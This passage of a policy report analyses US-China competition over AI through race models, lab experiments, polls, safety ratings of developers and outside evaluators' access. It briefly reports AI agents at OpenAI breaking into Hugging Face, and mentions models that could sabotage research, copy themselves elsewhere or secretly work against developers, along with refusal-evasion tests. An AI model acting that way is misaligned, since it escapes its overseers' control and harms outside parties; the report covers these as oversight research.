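In a prisoner's dilemma, each government would break a promise to hold back unless it faced a penalty for doing so. In a trust dilemma, each would keep the promise if it were sure that the other would, so inspections might be enough. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That expectation is doubtful while the most capable models come from companies that sell them to the public. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to the broader idea that the two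 governments could cooperate, because it found that adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government expecting gradual economic and military benefits from AI can try to stay ahead without threatening anyone's survival. If superintelligence were decisive but easy for its builders to control, only one of the three dangers would be removed.

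Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. They worry most about losing control of AI, which they think a race would make more likely by taking time and resources away from safety research. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence yet, and they warn that American efforts to win could prompt it to start.

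### Would the rival race anyway?

The disagreement between these arguments is mainly about whether the rival's behaviour depends on what the leader does. If China would go as fast as it could whatever the United States did, the United States could seek a longer lead without making China speed up, and could use the extra time for safety. If China's effort is a response to American effort, an American attempt to get ahead may cause a race.

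Armstrong and colleagues fix the lead and the enmity before the race begins, so their formula cannot settle whether seeking a lead improves safety. It does show that seeking a lead improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger percentage than it increases enmity. For example, if export controls increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raise the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.75, or 0.4, the same as before.

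The answer may differ between the Chinese government and developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The government does not appear to have committed itself to a race, though it might still be provoked into one, while the developers already want to build AGI. American restraint alone would probably not stop those companies, but it could affect how much money and compute the government gave them.

### What the models leave out

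Most of these models have one prize and one winner, but Anthropic and OpenAI can both earn billions even though neither has the best AI model for long. A developer that can do well in second place has less reason to take desperate risks. A single prize is more realistic if, as some people expect, AI improves itself so quickly that the first company to reach that stage stays ahead.

In the race models, work on safety slows a developer down or uses resources that could have gone toward speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which safety can pay for itself. A developer sells access to its AI model to other firms, which lose money when the model behaves badly and so are willing to pay more for a safer one. Competition for these customers could increase spending on safety, at least on preventing the failures they notice. It would do less to prevent a rare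 catastrophe that mostly harms other people, and the developer in this market is not liable for accidents.

Two-player models leave out competition within each country. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two identical players and notes that a real one might include private companies and smaller states. The American government sets national strategy but does not directly choose how long a company tests a model. If the pressure on Anthropic comes mainly from OpenAI, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would do little to reduce that pressure unless it also bound the companies.

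None of the models includes investors who decide how much to give each developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat each firm's resources as given, and Armstrong and colleagues do the same with each team's capability. But investors tend to favor successful companies. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, fell after DeepSeek released a cheaper AI model. If investors abandon companies that fall behind, a developer may cut corners to stay in business even when it has little chance of winning the race. If they are willing to fund a slower company for years, it can be more patient than these models predict.

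## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

Formal models assume that competitors work out their best strategy and follow it, but real people may misjudge the odds, distrust each other or simply want to win. Some researchers have therefore put volunteers into artificial races to see how often they choose speed over safety.

### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online to play rival technology companies. Their analysis covers 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of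 100 points, worth £2.

Unsafe choices exposed the winner to the risk of a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The loser faced no risk of a setback.

The table gives the average points a player would earn if both players made the same choice in every round, and how often people in the experiment chose unsafe development.

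| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, always developing unsafely earns more than always developing safely, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the players face a trust dilemma, so each does best by matching the other. Mistrust could explain many of the unsafe choices at 60%, where matching an unsafe rival earns 27 points instead of 5, but it is a poor explanation at 90%, where matching earns 7 instead of 5. Some participants probably misjudged the risk or cared more about winning than about the money.

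The researchers had expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They had also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they chose unsafe development. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. A player who had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after the rival made a safe move had a roughly 65% to 70% chance after the rival made an unsafe one. If developers behaved the same way, one company that shortened its tests could lead others to shorten theirs, even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

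The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead. The expected effect of falling behind appears when both players had just chosen safe development, but it is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

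Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increases risk-taking. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm people who had no part in the race.

### Playing governments and companies

People who work in AI might behave differently from online volunteers. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. In at least ten sessions, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four sessions for their own people.

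Four teams usually play, two as governments and two as companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides what its researchers will work on, without knowing what the other teams will do. It can keep some of its work secret. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice helps determine whether the system is safe.

When all research was public, the company teams almost always ended up racing each other. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, but often gave it low priority in their own research. Governments usually backed the companies from their own country. The Chinese team sometimes responded with force when two American companies raced each other and neglected safety, so competition within the United States could cause a conflict with China. Good outcomes almost always required the teams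 to cooperate, and agreements they drafted in a hurry near the end often broke down.

These are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and helped write the paper. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and the paper gives no count for most of these events. A race in the game is partly a product of its rules, which the designers wrote so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early. The difference between what company teams said about safety and what they did is more informative, because the rules allowed it but did not require it. But players may be more ruthless in a game than at work, where they could lose their jobs or hurt someone.

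### Does a message about China change people's minds?

Neither game tested the effect of race framing, because the designers did not vary how they described the competition. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment from the late 2010s that came closer to doing so. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

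The article about staying ahead of China made little difference to whether people wanted more spending on military AI or more cooperation with China. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military spending by 27%, according to GovAI.

This experiment may understate the effect of race framing. All participants, including those who saw no article, first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured the effect of telling people to win a race they had just heard about, which is probably smaller than the effect of introducing the idea.

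America's New Majority Project, a polling group that advises readers on how to use its results, found a much larger shift. At first, 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. When the pollsters asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, support for limits fell to 50% and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%.

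The poll had no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China. People who are asked the same question again may guess that the pollster expects a different answer, so the 16-point fall more likely overstates than understates the effect of mentioning China once. After hearing about China, half of the respondents still wanted limits.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. Compared with the plain description, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. According to The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams,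 whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

LSE (2024) reports that legislators, regardless of party, were as interested in ethical harm as in economic competitiveness. The race argument therefore attracts politicians' attention, but it does not seem to attract more than ethical arguments do. The study measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar, which takes much less commitment than voting for a bill.

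### What the public would give up

Most Americans consider US leadership in AI at least somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important. The 43% figure looks much lower than RAND's, but the two results are similar once the "somewhat important" answers are included. Neither question mentioned the trade-offs that leadership might involve.

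Most Americans choose AI safety over speed when asked to trade one for the other. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have favored both keeping the rules and having more advanced AI.

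Mentioning China does not necessarily change the result. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result.

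| Source | What people had to judge or choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Importance of American leadership, from 0 to 10 | 72% gave at least 6 |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of American leadership, in words | 43% extremely or very important |
| Vigers and Lall | Safety rules or the fastest development | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | Careful development or staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
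| America's New Majority Project | Limits or the fastest development, after considering China | 50% to 33% |

The last two rows differ partly because almost anyone can support being "careful", while "limits" suggest giving something up. Answers also depend on the alternative offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of likely voters chose to ban local data centres when the only other choice was data centres with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the ban when the other choice was data centres with safety requirements and other protections.

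A majority or plurality of Americans chose safety over speed in each of these polls that offered the choice. This makes it hard for a developer to argue that the public wants it to race whatever the consequences. But respondents didn't have to give anything up for their answers, and people who had to accept lower wages or fewer new medicines because of slower development might answer differently.

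The Chinese public seems less worried about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that varied in three ways, including whether they aimed at safety or innovation. Across all seven countries, they chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance (p = 0.072). China was nevertheless among the countries with the highest support for regulating AI in general.

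Other surveys show the same combination of optimism and support for regulation. In a KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. A Jamestown Foundation survey of elite Chinese students found that 85.3% wanted their government to regulate AI, although 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Support for regulation therefore does not imply a desire to slow AI down. Some Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

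### The missing experiment

Executives and senior researchers, rather than the public, decide when a model is ready for release, and they may be less cautious than the average citizen. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than other people did. No published experiment appears to have measured whether framing AI development as a race changes the safety decisions of people at frontier developers.

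Researchers could run one by giving developers' staff a realistic file on an unreleased model. Its test results would leave some doubt about whether the model could help with cyberattacks, and each person would say how many more weeks of testing they required. The files would be identical except for what they said about the competition:

- No rival is close to releasing a similar model.
- An American rival will probably release one next month.
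- A Chinese rival will probably release one next month.
- A Chinese rival will probably release one next month, and America must win the race.

Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of race framing from the pressure of having a competitor. Staff at Chinese developers could read the same files with the countries reversed.

If people's answers had a standard deviation of four weeks, such an experiment would need about 250 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-week difference between two of them. That is 1,000 people in total, so several companies would probably have to take part. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the laboratory race and tell half the American players that their rival was a Chinese company.

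People might also be more careful in a study than at work. To test real decisions, a developer could choose at random which of its release reviews included a briefing on competitors, then compare how long testing lasted with and without it. The experiment would have to include minor updates, because no company releases enough major models to give an answer quickly.

### What a listing does to a company

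The evidence on how a listing affects a company is better, but it comes from other industries. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed a listing with companies that filed for one but withdrew. Comparing listed companies with private ones in general would be misleading, because a company often lists just after a success, and its next inventions might look worse even if it had stayed private.

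Companies that withdraw may differ in other ways from those that list, so Bernstein also used movements in the Nasdaq index while banks were collecting orders from investors. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw, but it should have little direct effect on the quality of the company's research years later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 85% of companies complete their listing when the market rises and 75% do so when it falls. If the first group's later patents are 4% worse on average, the extra ten percentage points of listings must account for the difference. Listing would then make patents about 40% worse (4% divided by 0.10) at the companies whose listing depended on the market. A small difference between the two groups can therefore reveal a large effect on those companies.

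Bernstein found that the quality of companies' own inventions fell after they went public. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. An early draft, Bernstein (2011), estimated that novelty fell by 50%, while Third Way later described a 40% fall in quality over the five years after listing. But listed companies also attracted new staff and bought innovations from outside, so their total innovation may not have fallen as much.

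Economists who used a similar method in several countries found more favourable effects of listing. Companies became more profitable, sold more per employee and expanded into more countries. Both results could be right if listed companies put less effort into inventing products and more into selling them.

Some safety research resembles the work that suffered. Learning how to control much more capable models may take years to pay off, and investors can hardly judge its progress. The research also depends on a few specialists, whose shares may make them rich enough to leave after a listing. Customers and regulators may notice, however, if a developer doesn't test a model before release. A listed developer could therefore spend more on tests while neglecting the research that would make later models safe.

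Bernstein's estimate may not apply to Anthropic. It describes companies whose listing depended on market conditions, but Anthropic received far more orders for its shares than it needed even in a falling market. Anthropic's founders also hold a voting majority, which may protect long-term research from impatient shareholders.

Chinese developers also offer a small natural experiment. MiniMax and Z.ai completed their listings, while StepFun halted its own after the Shanghai corruption investigation, which was apparently unrelated to the quality of StepFun's research. Following Bernstein's reasoning, researchers could compare the three companies' safety work over the next few years. They would first need a measure of safety work that is comparable across the companies, and with only three companies, one departure or one new product could account for any difference.

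## Comparing safety effort across American and Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to a common measure of developers' safety work. It rates nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

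| Developer | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |

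The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33. Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance are missing, although Moonshot had the best Chinese model in August.

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese developers 0.74, a gap about half as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI, which are both American. The Independent reported that the Chinese companies had the lowest grades in the previous edition, from December 2025. Z.ai and Alibaba have since passed xAI because xAI fell from D to F, while Z.ai slipped from D to D- and Alibaba stayed at D-.

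### Documents and tests

Most of the grades are based on what companies publish or tell the institute. The main exception is the "current harms" area, where four of the nine indicators are results from safety benchmarks, which test how models behave. Converting the table's letter grades back into numbers gives the American developers an average of about 1.8 in risk assessment and the Chinese developers 0. In current harms, the averages are 1.5 and 1.4.

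Chinese developers may therefore do more to make their models behave well than their published documents suggest. But the current harms grade also covers scandals, which lowered two American companies' grades. Reviewers criticised xAI because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and Meta because of its record on children's safety. Journalists and courts probably expose such failures more often in the United States than in China, so the near-tie is not purely a result of testing.

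The institute also sent every company a questionnaire. The five that answered, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, took the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, though a minor one. A company willing to fill in a long form about safety may well take safety more seriously, but its answers also give the reviewers more to reward. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot check most of what companies report.

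Chinese law also makes the comparison harder. Developers that break China's rules on algorithm registration and security assessments can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company that already answers to a regulator has less reason to publish voluntary promises. However, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most severe risks of frontier AI, so the legal duties cannot fully replace the missing documents.

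Mistral objected that the index does not suit developers of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. All three Chinese developers in the table also publish open-weight models. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers. But this lack of control is also a reason for concern, because the company can't withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it.

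Ratings of safety frameworks are even less useful for comparing the two countries. The French nonprofit SaferAI scores each published framework on 65 criteria, where 0% means the document does not mention a measure and 100% means exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Chinese developers have published little that SaferAI could score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, lists twelve developers with a published policy, including companies from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China.

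Running the same tests on every model avoids this problem. The Beijing consultancy Concordia AI began doing so in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It monitors the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments follow no common standard, and that occasional outside tests cannot show whether risks are rising. Because Concordia is Chinese and tests models from both countries, its results are also a useful check on those of American evaluators such as CAISI.

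Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a newer, narrower rating of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks to try to get past a model's refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Tests of finished models measure how safe the models are, not how much effort developers put into safety. A developer could make its model safer with little effort by distilling a careful competitor's model, including its refusals. Another could spend heavily on learning to control future systems without improving its results on today's tests. Comparing effort therefore requires looking at the resources each developer puts into safety.

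### Staff, compute and research

The questionnaire asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into harmful answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes. With no American figure for comparison, Z.ai's small team is not evidence that Chinese developers employ fewer safety researchers.

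The best-known figure for safety compute comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

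The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every nine months, like the world's total AI compute, it would have grown sixteenfold by July 2026, and the promised amount would be 1.25% of what the company had. No developer in the index has published a newer figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety.

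The Future of Life Institute counted technical papers published between January 2023 and May 2026 that could help prevent extreme harm. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4, while xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai had none. The institute started with a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI, so it may have searched less thoroughly for those four companies' papers. It did not count the companies' other research, so these figures cannot be used to work out what share of each company's papers are about safety.

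Even so, a few missed papers can't explain a gap of 40 or more between the leaders and DeepSeek. General secrecy can't explain DeepSeek's zero either, because the company publishes a good deal about how it trains its models.

American developers also give some money to outside researchers:

- OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created.
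- Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year.
- Anthropic pays for a fellowship programme and usually gives approved researchers $1,000 of free access to its models.

The institute found no such grants from Meta, xAI or any of the Chinese developers. The grants are small for the companies that made them. OpenAI raised $122 billion the month after its pledge, about 16,000 times the amount it pledged. Two larger commitments are harder to classify. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, but its aims include health research as well as protection against AI's dangers. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic's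 share equals about three weeks of its compute costs in early 2026, and some of the safeguards may be products that Accenture's clients would pay for.

Chinese developers also help outside researchers by releasing open weights, which let anyone study DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models in detail. This is usually impossible with Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek also releases unfinished versions from different stages of training, which let researchers see how a model's behaviour developed. For an academic without a grant, this access may be worth more than $1,000 of credit. However, it costs DeepSeek little, and the company has commercial reasons to publish its weights anyway.

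Testing time is difficult to measure because it is hard to say when a model is finished. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests. In the same survey, two developers reported that no outside evaluator had spent more than three weeks testing their latest model before release. OpenAI added that outside tests ended only after many of its own teams were already using the model. The timing matters for some risks, because a model could sabotage the company's research or copy itself elsewhere before its public release. There are no comparable figures for Chinese developers.

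### Who is allowed to look inside

Outside evaluators gained much better access in late 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested models on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

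Anthropic has gone furthest in changing this. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

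The comparison makes Anthropic's outside review look stricter than it is. Anthropic chose METR, which can only publish, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiner, and the examiner can usually order it to change its behaviour. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

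METR takes no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware, although it acknowledges that several have given it free use of their models. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than three times the total of OpenAI's $7.5 million pledge and a year of Google DeepMind's grants. But METR still needs the companies' permission to enter, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

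OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
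- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models while they are being trained.

Apollo's terms limit what it can publish. It has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not suppress a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes these terms and welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme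 does not meet Altman's promise.

Conversations with employees matter because documents contain only what somebody thought worth writing down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave protection against blind spots as a reason for using outside evaluators. An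 employee with a worry that the company has not approved for discussion is a likely source of information about such blind spots.

No Chinese developer appears to have an equivalent. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as the partners in its pilot risk assessments. Chinese regulators have much more power over a developer than METR has over Anthropic, but the assessments they require do not explicitly cover risks such as a model escaping human control.

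Open weights partly make up for this. CAISI and other evaluators can test DeepSeek's models without asking the company, which cannot edit their reports. But they cannot examine how DeepSeek uses its models internally, whether it ignored warnings from its staff, or what it found in tests that it kept private. Embedded evaluators are meant to answer these questions.

### Do richer developers score higher?

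If more money lets developers do more safety work, the best-funded companies should have the best grades. A simple way to check is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. The comparison must count only money raised before June 2026, since later funding could not have affected the grades. For companies with a rich parent, planned capital spending is the nearest substitute for money raised.

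| Developer | Safety rank | Money available for 2026 | Money rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | At least $65 billion (private round) | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2 | $122 billion (private round) | 3 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Over $145 billion (Alphabet's capital spending) | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | Up to $145 billion (capital spending) | 2 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 5 | $0.6 billion (listing) | 7 | 4 |
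| Alibaba | 6 | $18 billion (a third of its three-year plan) | 6 | 0 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 7 | $31 billion (AI capital spending at the first-quarter rate) | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | No outside money yet | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 26. For n companies, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With eight companies this gives 1 − 156/504, or 0.69. That correlation looks strong, but with so few companies it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If money and safety were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about 0.74, in one direction or the other, roughly one time in 20.

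The result also depends on how and when one counts the money. Alphabet's and Meta's totals include data centres for other services. If counting only the money spent on frontier models put both companies just below Anthropic, the correlation would be 0.88, which is significant. If DeepSeek's first funding round had closed a few weeks earlier, DeepSeek would have ranked above Z.ai and the correlation would have been 0.62.

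Among the five American companies alone, the choice of definition matters even more, and it could be used to support either the claim that money improves safety or the claim that it doesn't. The correlation between the two is 0.1 with the figures in the table and 0.9 with the lower ranks for Alphabet and Meta.

Even a solid correlation would leave the cause unclear, because the companies differ in many ways. The top three are American, have been among the leading developers for years and keep the weights of their best models private. The three Chinese developers have less money and publish their weights. xAI and DeepSeek, at the bottom, were both founded in 2023 and have had less time to build safety teams and write policies. With eight companies, no statistical method can separate the effect of money from the effects of country, size, age and openness. Safety could also attract money, for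 example if cautious business customers prefer Claude and investors then back Anthropic because of its sales.

A better test would follow the same companies over time. If DeepSeek's grade rises in the editions after its $15 billion round while Alibaba's stays the same, that would be some evidence that money helps. This comparison would require the institute to keep its indicators and reviewers stable, but it added two indicators and one reviewer in the latest edition.

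### Did safety spending fall?

Critics sometimes say that developers are cutting back on safety, and sometimes that safety is not keeping up with capability. A developer that spends $100 million of a $1 billion budget on safety one year and $200 million of a $4 billion budget the next has doubled its safety spending but halved safety's share of the budget. Checking whether safety spending fell requires a company's figures for two years, and checking whether it lagged also requires the company's capability spending in those years. No frontier developer publishes either set of figures in a usable form.

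Whether the amount spent on safety or its share of the budget matters more depends on the work. Testing whether a model can help to make a biological weapon costs about the same whether the developer's budget is $1 billion or $4 billion, so a falling share may do no harm. Monitoring what AI agents do inside a company becomes more expensive as the agents multiply. If the safety budget doubles but the number of agents grows faster, a growing part of their activity could go unmonitored.

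The number of safety papers a developer publishes is a rough indication of its safety effort. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together published 22 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. In the first five months of 2026 they published 23, a rate of about 55 a year. The total didn't grow in 2025, when the world's AI compute was growing about two and a half times a year. This fits better with the claim that safety work is lagging than with the claim that it is shrinking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that work on responsible AI, a broader field that includes privacy and data rights, is growing but not keeping pace with the spread of AI.

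The companies included in the total differ widely. From 2024 to 2025, Anthropic's count rose from 11 to 20, while OpenAI's fell from 12 to 9, Google DeepMind's from 11 to 9 and Meta's from 5 to 1. OpenAI started a blog for unfinished safety research in December 2025, so some of its work may now appear there instead of in papers. A paper can also take one person a week or a large team a year, and the most expensive safety work, such as monitoring, may never lead to one.

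Developers' promises have more clearly weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that four leading American developers have weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. This isn't evidence about safety spending, because a company can loosen a promise while hiring more safety researchers.

The embedded evaluators may be the first outsiders able to determine how much effort a single company puts into safety. METR could ask Anthropic how much of its compute went to safety research, and how much to making models more capable, in 2025 and in 2026. METR might not be free to publish the answer because, according to Infobae, Anthropic treats information about its compute as commercially sensitive.

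## Decisions in which competition was given as the reason

Outsiders can see when a developer changes its safety rules and what reason it gives, though not how it divides its compute. The stated reason may not be the real one, because a company has an interest in blaming rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. It is still useful to know whether the company blamed a Chinese or an American rival, and whether it changed more than the wording of its rules.

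### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

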